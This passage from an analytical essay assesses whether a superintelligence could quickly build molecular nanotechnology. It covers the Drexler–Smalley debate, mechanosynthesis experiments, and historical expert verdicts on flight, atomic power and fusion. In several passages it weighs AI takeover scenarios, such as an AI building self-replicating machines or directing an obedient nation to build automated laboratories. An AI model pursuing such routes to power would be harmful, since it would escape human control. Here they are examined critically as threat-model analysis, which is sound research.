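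Barak and Edelman's claim about strategy needs a different test. Researchers could measure how far into the future each new model can predict events better than a simple rule, such as assuming that next year will be like this one. If better models extended that range from one year to five, the limit on long-term planning would be higher than Barak and Edelman suppose. Researchers could also set up real versions of their two hypothetical firms, but separating skill from luck would take many pairs of firms and several years.

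How far intelligence can overcome these limits will probably differ between fields. It might replace most experiments in materials science but few in medicine, and it might help little in predicting a revolution. Such differences would weaken the claim that a superintelligence could do almost anything quickly. They would also weaken the hope that one slow field will protect humanity, because an AI would need only one decisive route without many slow steps.

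## The dispute over molecular nanotechnology

The chemist Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize in 1996, wrote in Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* in 2001 that people would never see robots a few nanometres across that build things atom by atom. If he was right, even a superintelligence couldn't build them. Nobody has built one since, but experts' reasons for doubting them have changed a great deal.

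### Drexler's proposal

The engineer K. Eric Drexler made molecular nanotechnology famous in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. The book describes assemblers, machines that would position molecules so precisely that they could build almost anything, including more assemblers. Baum (2003) recounts in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* that Drexler thought assemblers could bring people close to immortality, but that self-copying assemblers and thinking machines also posed "basic threats to people and to life on Earth". According to *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, he expected assemblers within 30 years.

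Chemists usually make molecules by mixing ingredients and letting them collide at random. In mechanosynthesis, a machine would instead press a reactive molecule against a chosen spot so that it bonds there, and would then have to let go of it. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal compares this to laying bricks by gluing your hand to a brick, gluing the brick to the foundation and ripping your hand away.

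One assembler wouldn't achieve much. Smalley's article imagined one that places a billion atoms a second. Twelve grams of carbon contain about $6 \times 10^{23}$ atoms, so it would need

$$\frac{6 \times 10^{23}}{10^{9}} = 6 \times 10^{14} \text{ seconds} \approx 19 \text{ million years}$$

to put them together. If the assembler could first copy itself, and the copies could do the same, 30 doublings would produce about a billion machines, and they could finish the job in a week. This is why self-replication matters so much to the idea.

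Drexler's later book *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his doctoral thesis, describes something more like an ordinary factory. Conveyors carry molecular parts to fixed machines, which join them into larger ones. The factory would fit on a desk and could build another factory, but it has no swarm of roaming robots. In a conversation summarised by Open Philanthropy (2015), Drexler asked people to distinguish between what he proposed in each book and what other enthusiasts have proposed. An objection to one of these proposals may not apply to the others.

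### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Finney (2001) quoted two of Smalley's objections in a mailing list post, *Re: SciAm: nano and cryonics*. The first, the fat fingers problem, is that how an atom bonds depends on all the atoms near it, so Smalley argued that a robot would need a separate finger to control each of them. But fingers are made of atoms too, and that many fingers wouldn't fit into a space one nanometre wide. The second, the sticky fingers problem, is that an atom will also bond to the finger that carries it, so the robot often couldn't release it in the right place. Smalley thought both problems were unavoidable and concluded that self-replicating mechanical nanobots "are simply not possible in our world".

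Drexler replied with an open letter, which the magazine Chemical & Engineering News published in December 2003 with three more letters between the two men. Drexler called the argument about fingers a straw man. He had proposed to position reactive molecules, not to control every atom separately. While molecules react, most of their atoms stay bonded to their neighbours, which hold them in place. Enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without such fingers.

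Smalley answered that fingers couldn't handle larger building blocks either, and then took up the comparison with enzymes. Enzymes work in water, he wrote, so a machine that used them could never make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. He said a machine that worked without water would need "a vast area of chemistry that has eluded us for centuries". Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. He said they would control where and at what angle molecules meet, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. In his last letter, Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together doesn't make them react the right way, just as pushing a boy and a girl together doesn't make them fall in love. He expected the list of reactions that would work reliably to be "a very, very short list".

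Smalley objected that an assembler would need a finger for each atom, but this didn't apply to Drexler's proposal, and living cells do precise chemistry without such fingers. Smalley's objection about water didn't apply either, although Drexler had invited it by making a comparison with enzymes. The sticky fingers problem was partly relevant, because a tool that carries atoms by bonding to them has to release them. Whether it can do so depends on the particular tool and surface, and can't be determined from a general law of physics.

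Smalley's doubt about the list of reactions was the objection that most directly addressed Drexler's proposal. Everything Drexler wanted to build depended on finding reactions that work, and nobody had demonstrated even one of the basic steps in a laboratory. Still, a short list might be enough, since ribosomes build every protein in the body by repeating essentially one reaction.

The physicist Philip Moriarty, a critic of Drexler, reached a similar verdict. In an interview quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*, he says Smalley raised some important criticisms but "misunderstood key aspects of mechanosynthesis".

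Smalley had some excuse for attacking a broader claim than the one Drexler was defending by then. The "Universal Assemblers" section of *Engines of Creation* says assemblers could bond atoms "in virtually any stable pattern". But as Open Philanthropy points out, the book also says the technology couldn't build everything that could exist.

By the end, Smalley's argument was weaker than he seemed to realise. He took Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as a sign that the idea couldn't work. But nobody had a working strategy for an aeroplane in 1850 either. Not knowing how to do something is a good reason to expect it to take a long time, but it isn't enough to conclude that it can't be done.

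Both men also had worries beyond chemistry. Drexler suspected that Smalley wanted to protect research funding from frightening stories. Smalley told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children," after reading school essays in which nearly half the pupils assumed self-replicating nanobots were possible. Ralph Merkle, who had worked on mechanosynthesis, counted eight letters from readers in the Foresight Institute's *Letters about Drexler/Smalley debate*: five for molecular manufacturing, one against and two sceptical. We can't tell who was right from the men's motives or from the letters.

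### The National Academies review

The US Congress asked for an expert judgement in a law it passed the same month. A committee took on the task, held a workshop in 2005, and published its findings in the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of a longer review.

The committee found that the technical arguments for Drexler's factories "make use of accepted scientific knowledge". It didn't say that physics forbids the factories, but it found their feasibility hard to evaluate because nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas. Researchers could model the tools on a computer but not build them. Researchers can calculate that a structure would be stable without knowing how to make it. A finished stone arch is stable, for example, but it needs scaffolding until the last stone is in.

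The committee compared this work to Tsiolkovsky's early paper on space rockets and to studies of space elevators. Rockets have reached space, but nobody has built a space elevator, so the comparison allows for either success or failure. The committee concluded that the eventual speed, error rates and range of reactions of such factories "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It recommended funding experiments.

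Drexler calls these recommendations favourable, and they are more favourable than "never". But they don't support expecting nanofactories soon any more than they support expecting none at all. The review replaced a claim about physics with an acknowledgement that the answer is unknown, and a far more capable researcher might or might not be able to find it.

### Ten months with diamond

Moriarty, who works at the University of Nottingham, moves single molecules with a scanning probe microscope, an instrument that scans a surface with a very fine tip. In 2004 he wrote an eight-page critique of a scheme for the first steps towards building with diamond, proposed by Robert Freitas, who also built on Drexler's ideas. The physicist Richard Jones published the critique on his blog. In *Is mechanosynthesis feasible? The debate moves up a gear*, Jones (2004) wrote that one of the scheme's central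 assumptions, about how a tool would grow, was probably unrealistic.

Jones also complained that Drexler's followers respond to a failure with "if x doesn't work, then we'll just try y". This is very close to the reply that a superintelligence would use some other means. The reply is good when someone claims only that one of many methods will work, because a single failure hardly weakens that claim, but it is much less convincing when they claim that nearly all of them will. *Engines of Creation* made the second kind of claim, so Jones was right that each failed system counts against it. An AI might need only one working method to win a conflict, but fifty failures in a row should still make people wonder whether any of the methods would work.

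Hal Finney objected that Moriarty was mostly criticising Freitas and asking Drexler for a prototype that was still too far off. In the comments on *Is mechanosynthesis feasible? The debate continues* (2005), another reader argued that Drexler was describing a mature technology, so his ideas shouldn't be judged by the tools of 2005. Moriarty answered that Drexler had worked out the large machinery in detail but glossed over the basic chemical steps it all depends on. He didn't consider Drexler a crank. He thought Drexler had chosen the materials in *Nanosystems* carefully, but that it was a mistake to assume the same approach would work with almost any others.

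Moriarty then joined the project he had criticised, the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Freitas and Merkle led. It had produced a series of theoretical papers but no experiments. In August 2008 the Nanofactory Collaboration (2008) announced that a British research council had given Moriarty £1.53 million over five years to try mechanosynthesis on diamond.

He stopped working with diamond after ten months. He told titotal that his team had obtained only a few blurry images of the surface. Diamond surfaces are difficult to prepare, and diamond is so hard that it ruins the microscope's tip, which then takes a long time to restore. If researchers can't see the surface, they can't tell whether they have put an atom on it. The team moved to silicon, which was much easier to work with, and managed to flip a tiny mechanical switch.

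None of this had featured in the debate between Drexler and Smalley. Even if the chemistry had worked, the project would have stalled because nobody could see what they were doing. titotal thinks a theorist would easily miss a problem like this. The problem is also fairly shallow, since a better microscope might have changed the result. One team spent less than a year on one material, so the failure is weak evidence about whether the work was possible, though it shows that the work was harder than the Collaboration had expected.

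The Collaboration planned to have working commercial nanofactories by 2030, and other supporters were more optimistic. In 1999 Yudkowsky noted that Drexler had been giving a ballpark figure of 2015, and wrote, "My own guess would be no later than 2010." These forecasts assumed human researchers, so they don't directly refute a claim about superintelligence. But the forecasters misjudged how many obstacles lay between a plausible design and a working machine, and anyone who now forecasts what an AI could build has to make the same kind of judgement.

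### "Diamondoid bacteria"

Yudkowsky's *AGI ruin* describes the machines an AI might build as "diamondoid bacteria". titotal looked for research on diamondoid bacteria and found none. Google Scholar had no matches for the phrase, and its earliest use online was a tweet by Yudkowsky from September 2021. Research does exist on "diamondoid mechanosynthesis", the subject of the Nanofactory Collaboration's papers. To most chemists, diamondoids are a family of small, cage-shaped molecules of carbon and hydrogen. Supporters of molecular nanotechnology also apply the word to almost any strong, stiff material, including sapphire.

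The papers seemed competent to titotal, but they reported problems. In one set of simulations, the better of two tools left its pair of carbon atoms on the diamond in only one attempt out of five. A later paper reported success every time, which titotal doubted but didn't feel qualified to dismiss. The tools also tended to stick to one another. So Smalley's "sticky fingers" problem had a real counterpart, which researchers could calculate and perhaps design around.

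titotal thought the field looked "fairly dead" by 2023 and guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they ever came. Moriarty agreed that Yudkowsky's scenario was "a long, long, loooong way" off, but neither said it was physically impossible.

Part of that verdict is now out of date. In May 2026, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues reported in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* that they had placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on silicon. They made a pattern of nine pairs and also added new pairs to ones already in place. Freitas and Merkle are co-authors. Their employer, CBN Nano Technologies, was once Nanofactory Corporation. The Canadian Bank Note Company bought it in 2017, according to *Frontiers of Longevity Science*.

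In 2023, titotal wrote that depositing a single pair of carbon atoms "turned out to be too hard". Three years later, Cowie and colleagues deposited such pairs with 93 percent success, though on silicon rather than diamond and at four degrees above absolute zero. An objection that nobody knows how to do something can become outdated in this way without any superintelligence.

It is still a very long way from a factory. The largest structure for which Cowie and colleagues give success rates took four steps, which worked 93, 97, 92 and 84 percent of the time. The chance of getting through all four is therefore

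$$0.93 \times 0.97 \times 0.92 \times 0.84 \approx 0.70.$$

With 1,000 steps, each at the best of those rates, the chance of no mistakes would be

$$0.97^{1000} \approx 6 \times 10^{-14},$$

or about one in 17 trillion. A piece of diamond the size of a bacterium contains something like 180 billion atoms. Builders can correct mistakes as they go, as cells do, and success rates can improve quickly. In a companion paper, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, managed to add carbon to bare silicon in only 54 percent of attempts, but they removed silicon atoms successfully in all 163 attempts with a redesigned tool. Drexler's factories would need about the reliability of a computer's switches, at around a million operations a second. The experiments don't yet show whether anyone can reach that.

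### Kokotajlo and titotal

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, replied to titotal the same day. He accepted that ordinary human science probably wouldn't produce nanofactories within our lifetimes, but asked whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years. The two then gave their estimates.

| Question | Kokotajlo | titotal |
|---|---|---|
| Is a self-copying diamondoid nanofactory possible in principle? | about 80% | 0 to 10% |
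| Is some impressive self-replicating machine possible, in any material? | 95% | above 95% |
| Will superintelligences actually produce something of the kind? | about 50% | probably not within a few years |
| Will it be diamondoid? | about 5% | no figure |

Kokotajlo and titotal disagree sharply about whether diamondoid machines are possible in principle, but this hardly affects the rest of the argument, because Kokotajlo doesn't expect anyone to use diamondoid. He thinks a merely good material would take far less research. If titotal convinced him that diamondoid machines were impossible, he would have to lower his 50 percent estimate by only about five points.

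Their agreement in the second row is weaker than it looks. Kokotajlo was talking about a machine "dramatically more impressive" than ordinary life and much easier to program. The other estimate was for anything that beats bacteria and viruses, which would include a bacterium only slightly better than existing ones, and its author admitted having "no idea how impressive the limits of possibility are".

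Another commenter, Muireall, pointed out that changing the material also has a drawback. Drexler's supporters like diamondoid because it is stiff enough for a machine to put each part exactly where it should go. A machine made of something softer would work more like a cell, with parts drifting about, steps that often fail, and a system for repairs. It might still be impressive, but we couldn't assume it would have the abilities that Drexler calculated for stiff machines.

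However, Kokotajlo and titotal agree that a galaxy full of superintelligences could almost certainly build any possible nanofactory given a million years. They also agree that a shortage of brilliant ideas wouldn't be the main constraint on Earth. Kokotajlo suspects the main constraint would be either experimental data or computing power for simulations, while titotal expects it to be experiments.

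So most of the disagreement is about how much research a million superintelligences could do. Kokotajlo suggests spreading one's uncertainty about how much is needed over many powers of ten. Suppose, using invented figures, that the remaining research is somewhere between 1 and $10^{10}$ times everything people have done so far, with every power of ten equally likely. If the superintelligences could do $10^{5}$ times as much research as people have done, they would have a 50 percent chance of success. If slow laboratories limited them to $10^{2}$ times as much, the chance would be 20 percent. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about carbon and still give estimates this different. Kokotajlo admitted that he had made up his own estimate of 50 percent, and said that as far as he could tell titotal was doing the same.

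titotal and Kokotajlo disagreed about how quickly the laboratory work could be done. titotal argued that it would go at human speed if people did the experiments, and that having machines do them would require an automated laboratory, which would probably take more than a few years to build. Kokotajlo thought a million superintelligences could build one in a year or two with the help of an obedient nation, whose people would only do the manual work. He expected that many superintelligences to exist by 2030. titotal doubted the date, doubted that so many AI systems would cooperate, and asked why nobody in the obedient nation would warn the rest of the world.

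Most of these questions are about how soon superintelligence arrives, whose side it is on, how fast robots can build laboratories, and whether people can keep a secret, which a chemist can't answer. Nanotechnology also can't explain how an AI takes over if the AI must already control a country to make it, because by then the AI has won much of the conflict.

titotal wrote that no AI can work out that a labmate has been contaminating the samples. GPT-6 Astra misread its own faulty experiment, which suggests that AIs still had trouble spotting such problems in 2026.

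Jessica Wen, who had studied materials science, said she would be surprised if this were the only theoretical threat that engineering problems make very unlikely in practice. Kokotajlo thought she was drawing the wrong conclusion. He argued that Yudkowsky was an amateur making a first guess, whose failure to find a workable method is very little evidence about what a million superintelligences could find. He added that people in the 19th century couldn't have explained how to build most 20th-century inventions, but some of them could have predicted heavier-than-air flight.

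They could, but they had already seen birds fly. They would also have predicted some things that never arrived, which a list of successful inventions leaves out. Kokotajlo is right that one bad guess by an amateur is little evidence about what is possible, but it is stronger evidence about how far to trust the same person's next specific guess, especially when that person had expected this technology by 2010.

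### From "diamondoid" to "covalently bonded"

Yudkowsky joined the discussion in November 2023. He wrote that he had mostly switched to saying "covalently bonded" bacteria, because "diamondoid" made people panic about there being no known way to build a diamond lattice by mechanosynthesis.

In a covalent bond, atoms share electrons. Taken literally, the new phrase describes every bacterium, since covalent bonds hold together its DNA, its proteins and nearly everything else in it. Yudkowsky evidently means something narrower. He argues in a comment that the machinery of life is weak because "static cling" holds it together at its weakest joints. The new machines would have strong bonds there too. In *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*, bhauth answers the comment point by point.

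The change might be only in wording. Supporters of nanotechnology had long used "diamondoid" for many stiff materials. If Yudkowsky always used the word that broadly, he has only dropped a term that misled chemists, and Moriarty's difficulties with diamond were never evidence against the claim.

But the new phrase also changes what supports the claim. Yudkowsky chose nanotechnology as his minimum example because people had analysed in detail what it could do. That analysis, in *Nanosystems*, is about stiff, diamond-like structures. A broader class of machines is more likely to include one that works, and titotal's 95 percent suggests how easy it is to accept the broadest version. But nobody has calculated what an unspecified covalently bonded machine could do, so it can't serve as a minimum estimate of an AI's abilities until someone describes it in more detail.

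The narrower meaning is also open to dispute. According to bhauth, the strength of a large object depends more on its cracks and internal structure than on its bonds. Thin films of laboratory-grown diamond can be weaker than carbon fibre, and natural selection has produced spider silk, which can be stronger than steel. bhauth adds that animals lack diamond bones because enzymes can't control the highly reactive ingredients needed to make diamond, not because evolution overlooked the possibility. The ingredients of ordinary bone, by contrast, dissolve in water. One commenter questioned this at first but came to think that making diamond with enzymes would be very hard.

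Several readers wondered why the strength of materials mattered. One pointed out that people can already make very strong materials, and this doesn't let them kill everyone. Another thought nanotechnology mattered because it might let an AI quickly build its own replacement for chip factories and their worldwide supply chains. If so, the machines would need to be quick to develop and able to make computers, and being tougher than bone would be a minor advantage. A third replied that sceptics want evidence for exactly this ability to do without supply chains and slow experiments.

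Yudkowsky's change of wording therefore makes his claim harder to refute and more likely to be true, but the claim also loses the support of most of the detailed work that made nanotechnology a persuasive example. He could restore some of that support by saying which abilities the new machines need and why a material other than diamond could provide them.

### Drexler's later view

Drexler had been thinking about AI all along. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2018), a talk about how advanced AI is likely to emerge, he recalls discussing AI safety around 1990 with Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer who chaired his doctoral committee. He says that for years people could talk about nanotechnology but not about advanced AI, and then the situation reversed.

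Drexler still believes in atomically precise factories. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, on his website AI Prospects, he returns to a paper he wrote in 1981, five years before *Engines of Creation*. It proposed designing proteins that fit together into simple molecular machines, then using those machines to build better ones. Protein design proved so difficult that progress was disappointing for 40 years. He thinks AI has now removed that obstacle. He expects the rest of the path to be long, with several generations of materials and machines between designed proteins and a factory, and he expects AI to determine how fast the work goes.

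This route doesn't start with a microscope tip and a diamond surface, so Moriarty's ten months are little evidence about it. It would still have to move beyond proteins at some point, and titotal asks how a wobbly biological machine would be better than a precise, computer-controlled one at keeping two tools from sticking together.

Yet Drexler tells readers that they can largely set the subject aside. "AI is pivotal; physical technologies are secondary," he writes. He argues that better robots, more factories and automated research have broadly similar implications and require technology that is much less speculative. He is discussing how AI could help people achieve large goals, not how it could kill them, so he isn't claiming that an argument for extinction needs no mechanism. But Drexler, who did the most to make nanotechnology famous, no longer rests his case for AI's importance on it,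 and he calls the old quarrel over tiny fingers "pointless" and "toxic".

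## What earlier disputes over feasibility show about expert verdicts

In 1775 the Academy of Sciences in Paris decided to stop examining designs for perpetual-motion machines. Inventors have kept producing them, and none has worked. People rarely quote this decision, but collections of famous mistakes are full of scientists who said that people would never fly or get useful energy from atoms. Smalley's verdict on tiny robots could still prove right or wrong. For arguments about AI, it matters whether people at the time could have told the correct verdicts from the mistaken ones by looking at the experts' reasons.

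### Newcomb on flight

In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), Simon Newcomb, one of the most eminent American astronomers of his day, asked whether a machine could carry a person through the air. He compared two flying machines of the same shape, one twice as long, wide and high as the other. The larger weighs $2^3 = 8$ times as much but has only $2^2 = 4$ times the wing area, so each square metre of wing must support twice the weight. He concluded that the first successful machine would carry nothing heavier than an insect, and that carrying a man would take "some new metal or some new force".

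The arithmetic is right, and it helps explain why no bird is as big as a horse. But lift also grows with the square of the speed, so the larger machine can stay up by flying $\sqrt{2}$ times as fast, or about 41 percent faster. It then needs about 41 percent more engine power per kilogram, and petrol engines were quickly becoming lighter and more powerful.

Newcomb raised another objection in October 1903, in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024). He asked how an aeroplane could stop without falling, since only its speed keeps it up, and he doubted that any inventor had solved this even on paper. Yet Otto Lilienthal had made some 2,000 glides in the 1890s, landing by slowing down just above the ground. Eight weeks after Newcomb's article appeared, the Wright brothers flew a machine made mostly of wood, cloth and wire.

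Newcomb's objection was that nobody knew how to build a practicable flying machine, but he stated it almost as a law of physics. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quotes him as considering it proved that "no possible combination of known substances, known forms of machines" and known forces could make one. To prove that, he would have had to rule out every combination, and he had considered only a few.

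There was also evidence against Newcomb's view. In 1896 Samuel Langley had flown a steam-powered model with wings about four metres across for more than half a mile. He then announced in McClure's, the magazine that later published Newcomb's prediction about insects, that he had completed "the demonstration of the practicability of mechanical flight" (excerpted by Library of America, 2013). In 1908 Newcomb still doubted that flying had much of a future, according to The Dominion's *The Limits of Flight* (1908).

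### Rutherford and Szilard

Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, made a better argument but was still wrong. In September 1933, he told a scientific meeting that experiments had shown the hope of releasing energy by splitting atoms to be moonshine (Ashburton Guardian, *Splitting the Atom*, 1933). Nine years later, Enrico Fermi ran the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction under a Chicago grandstand (Wattenberg, *The Birth of the Nuclear Age*, 1993).

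Rutherford was talking about experiments in which physicists fired protons at atoms. Protons and nuclei both have a positive charge, so they repel each other, and Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* puts direct hits at about one in a million tries. Suppose that each hit released 50 times the energy of the proton that caused it, a figure invented for illustration. The energy released, as a share of the energy used, would be

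$$\frac{50}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.00005,$$

or 0.005 percent. The method would have to become 20,000 times better just to break even. Albert Einstein compared it to shooting in the dark at scarce birds. A physics blog, Backreaction (2011), calls Rutherford's remark perfectly reasonable in context, and nobody runs a power station this way today.

But Rutherford's conclusion went beyond proton beams. Leo Szilard, a physicist in London, read about the speech in The Times and soon thought of a different method, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*. Neutrons have no charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If a nucleus that absorbed one neutron gave off two, the reaction could sustain itself without a beam. Rutherford's margin of 20,000 didn't apply to this method, because it measured only how much better the beam would have to be.

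On the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the historian Alex Wellerstein examines Szilard's 1934 patent and disputes the view that Szilard was right in 1933 and Rutherford should have listened. Szilard didn't know of any element that would behave as he needed, and he relied partly on particles that nobody had observed. One of the reactions he suggested would have used up energy instead of releasing it. Wellerstein thinks a physicist at the time could reasonably have dismissed the patent, though one reader replied that Rutherford himself had proposed such particles in 1920. Physicists didn't discover fission, the reaction Szilard needed, until the end of 1938.

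The accurate verdict on atomic power in 1933 was that nobody knew how to produce it. Rutherford had strong grounds for rejecting one method but much weaker grounds for rejecting the goal. An expert who refutes one way for an AI to cause harm likewise has much weaker grounds for ruling out harm altogether.

Experts' words can also hide how confident they are. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from the online resources for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives an example from 1939, after the discovery of fission. The physicist Isidor Rabi asked Fermi about Szilard's chain reaction, and Fermi answered, "Nuts!" When Rabi pressed him, Fermi explained that he meant a remote possibility, and then that "remote" meant 10 percent. Rabi objected that 10 percent isn't remote if people might die of it.

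### Atmospheric ignition and Castle Bravo

During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might heat the air enough to fuse its nuclei, starting a reaction that would spread around the world. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work on the American bomb, found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. Teller and two colleagues later also concluded in a report that there was no danger.

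A fire spreads only if the burning part heats the next part enough to light it. Teller and his colleagues found that very hot air would radiate energy away faster than nuclear reactions could supply it, even on very generous estimates of the bomb's temperature. The first test, in July 1945, didn't ignite the atmosphere, and neither did hundreds of later ones.

This was a claim that physics forbids something, and it had two strengths. First, it didn't require precise data. Nobody had measured how readily the relevant reactions occur, as Physics Today points out, but physicists could assume values that favoured the fire and check whether it still went out. Second, it was about the air, so it applied to bombs of any design that didn't exceed those temperatures, whereas Rutherford's argument applied only to beams.

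The physicists still disagreed about how certain to be. In a passage quoted on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, Teller and his colleagues called for more work because of "the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations". Decades later, a letter in a scientific journal repeated a story that the wartime scientists had put the chance of disaster at about three in a million. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Bethe's reply: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Bethe was describing the result of the calculation, but how much to trust that result also depends on the chance that the calculation contains a mistake.

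The safe test in 1945 is only weak evidence that the physicists had reasoned well. A disaster would have left nobody to discuss it, and even if the real chance of disaster had been 1 percent, the test would probably still have gone safely.

In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Scientists expected the test, called Castle Bravo, to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had left out an important reaction. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

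Physicists at Los Alamos made both calculations. For Castle Bravo, they needed a best estimate of the yield, so leaving out anything important would make it wrong. For the question of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, they needed to know only which of two quantities was larger. A mistake that makes a danger look 2.5 times smaller than it is would overturn a conclusion with a twofold safety margin but not one with a tenfold margin.

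### Forecasts that something could be done

Tsiolkovsky's 1903 calculation, which favoured liquid fuel over gunpowder for reaching space, rests on an equation for the speed $v$ that a rocket gains by burning its fuel:

$$v = u \ln \frac{m_0}{m_1},$$

where $u$ is the speed of the exhaust, $m_0$ is the rocket's mass at launch and $m_1$ is its mass when the fuel runs out. In modern round figures, getting into orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air. The exhaust from liquid hydrogen and oxygen moves at about 4.4 kilometres per second, so the rocket must start at $e^{9.4/4.4} \approx 8.5$ times its final mass. Gunpowder exhaust moves at about 1 kilometre per second, so a gunpowder rocket would have to start at $e^{9.4} \approx 12{,}000$ times its final mass.

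The first ratio is difficult for an engineer to achieve, and the second is hopeless. Tsiolkovsky didn't have to imagine every possible rocket, because his equation applies to all of them, but Newcomb's comparison applied only to machines that flew at the same speed.

Epoch AI's other example is Arthur C. Clarke, who was about 19 years early in proposing satellites that relay communications around the world. A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator takes a day to circle the Earth, so it stays above the same spot, and three of them can cover nearly the whole globe. Clarke was right about the orbit, which gravity determines. But he was writing two years before the invention of the transistor, so he expected the satellites to have crews who could replace burnt-out radio valves.

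In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman estimated that all the books ever written contained about $10^{15}$ bits of information. He calculated that if each bit took 100 atoms, they would fit into a cube about an eighth of a millimetre wide. He knew storage this dense was physically possible because DNA stores a bit in about 50 atoms.

The online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* call Feynman's observations remarkably prescient and compare his cube with a modern memory card. The card's storage element is 0.6 millimetres wide and holds about a fifty-seventh as much data as the cube would. By those figures, the cube would store data about 6,000 times as densely. Feynman was right that computers could become vastly smaller, but engineers haven't reached the density he calculated.

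Tsiolkovsky, Clarke and Feynman claimed that physics allowed something. Such a claim is easier to get right than a claim that something is impossible, because one working design is enough to prove it, while a claim of impossibility must hold for every design. A claim of possibility that gives no date also can't be wrong about timing.

### Fusion power and the missing date

Fusion powers the sun, so physicists knew from the start that it could release energy. They were much less successful at predicting when it would supply electricity. *Fusion power's future* (Turchi, 2022) looks back on 60 years in the field and reports that a reactor was expected to be 10 years away when the research programmes were 10 years old, 20 years away after 20 years, and 30 years away after 30.

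In *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) collected 45 publications that estimated how many years away fusion power was. Adding the typical estimate from each period to the year it was made gives the date when people then expected fusion power.

| Year | Estimated wait | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 19.3 years | 2012 |
| 2003 | 28.3 years | 2031 |
| 2013 | 27.8 years | 2041 |
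| 2023 | 17.8 years | 2041 |

Takeda and colleagues conclude that the old joke that fusion is always 30 years away is wrong. The expected date slipped by 19 years in the first decade and by about 10 in the second, then stopped slipping. These figures are rough, partly because they include publications that only repeated the joke.

Researchers have since achieved ignition, a fusion reaction that releases more energy than the lasers deliver to the fuel. The National Ignition Facility in California has done it at least ten times, according to Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always '10 Years Away'?*, from May 2026. But its lasers fire at most about three times a day, and a power station would need about ten shots a second, nearly 300,000 times as many. It would also need materials that can withstand years of intense heat and radiation.

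Carlos Romero Talamás, who runs a fusion company, tells Gizmodo that the optimistic dates for fusion were missed mainly because they assumed funding that never came. He has an interest in saying so, but such forecasts do depend on how much work people put in, as the ones about nanofactories did. Fusion also shows that a lot of engineering can remain after the physics works.

### The mistakes people remember

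In 1962 Clarke proposed as a law that when a distinguished but elderly scientist says something is impossible, he is very probably wrong. His examples included Newcomb and Rutherford. People who expect a great deal from superintelligence can cite the same cases whenever an expert objects.

But famous cases are a biased sample of expert verdicts. Newcomb's 1901 article also discusses a Congress-funded attempt to make rain by exploding dynamite in the sky over Texas. Newcomb defended the scientists who had been ridiculed for calling the idea absurd. He argued that air wouldn't release its moisture without the right conditions, any more than an engine would run without fuel. He was right, but almost nobody remembers that, and he is known instead for writing that flight by heavier-than-air machines was impractical, "if not utterly impossible". Today in Science History hasn't found a source for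 that line (*Science Quotes by Simon Newcomb*).

Suppose experts dismiss 1,000 ideas and are wrong about 20 of them. People later remember 10 of the mistakes, because they make good stories, and only two of the correct dismissals. The experts were wrong in 10 of the 12 remembered cases, or 83 percent, but in only 2 percent of all their dismissals. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

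The record can also make experts look more accurate than they were. A dismissal may discourage people from trying an idea, and if nobody tries it, a mistaken dismissal won't be exposed. Some of the 980 apparently correct dismissals might therefore be undiscovered mistakes.

### What reviews of forecasts have found

In Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Luke Muehlhauser looked for better evidence than anecdotes and found it hard to learn much from past forecasts. Many are too vague to check, such as a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Forecasters seldom said how confident they were, and there is usually no simple rival forecast to compare theirs with.

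Scores also depend on who does the scoring. An admirer rated a list of predictions by the futurist Ray Kurzweil 86 percent accurate. The programmer Dan Luu checked the same list and got 7 percent.

The reviews that do exist give very different results. In one, *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright had a panel of experts judge 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed in 1967 as very likely by 2000. The panel found that about 45 percent had come true in time. Kahn and Wiener had said they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the forecasts. Muehlhauser considers this hugely overconfident in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016).

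*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that US Army scientists judged 81 forecasts from the 1990s about the year 2020 to be 76 percent accurate on average. It also describes a study in which only 14 percent of forecasts made 11 or more years ahead succeeded.

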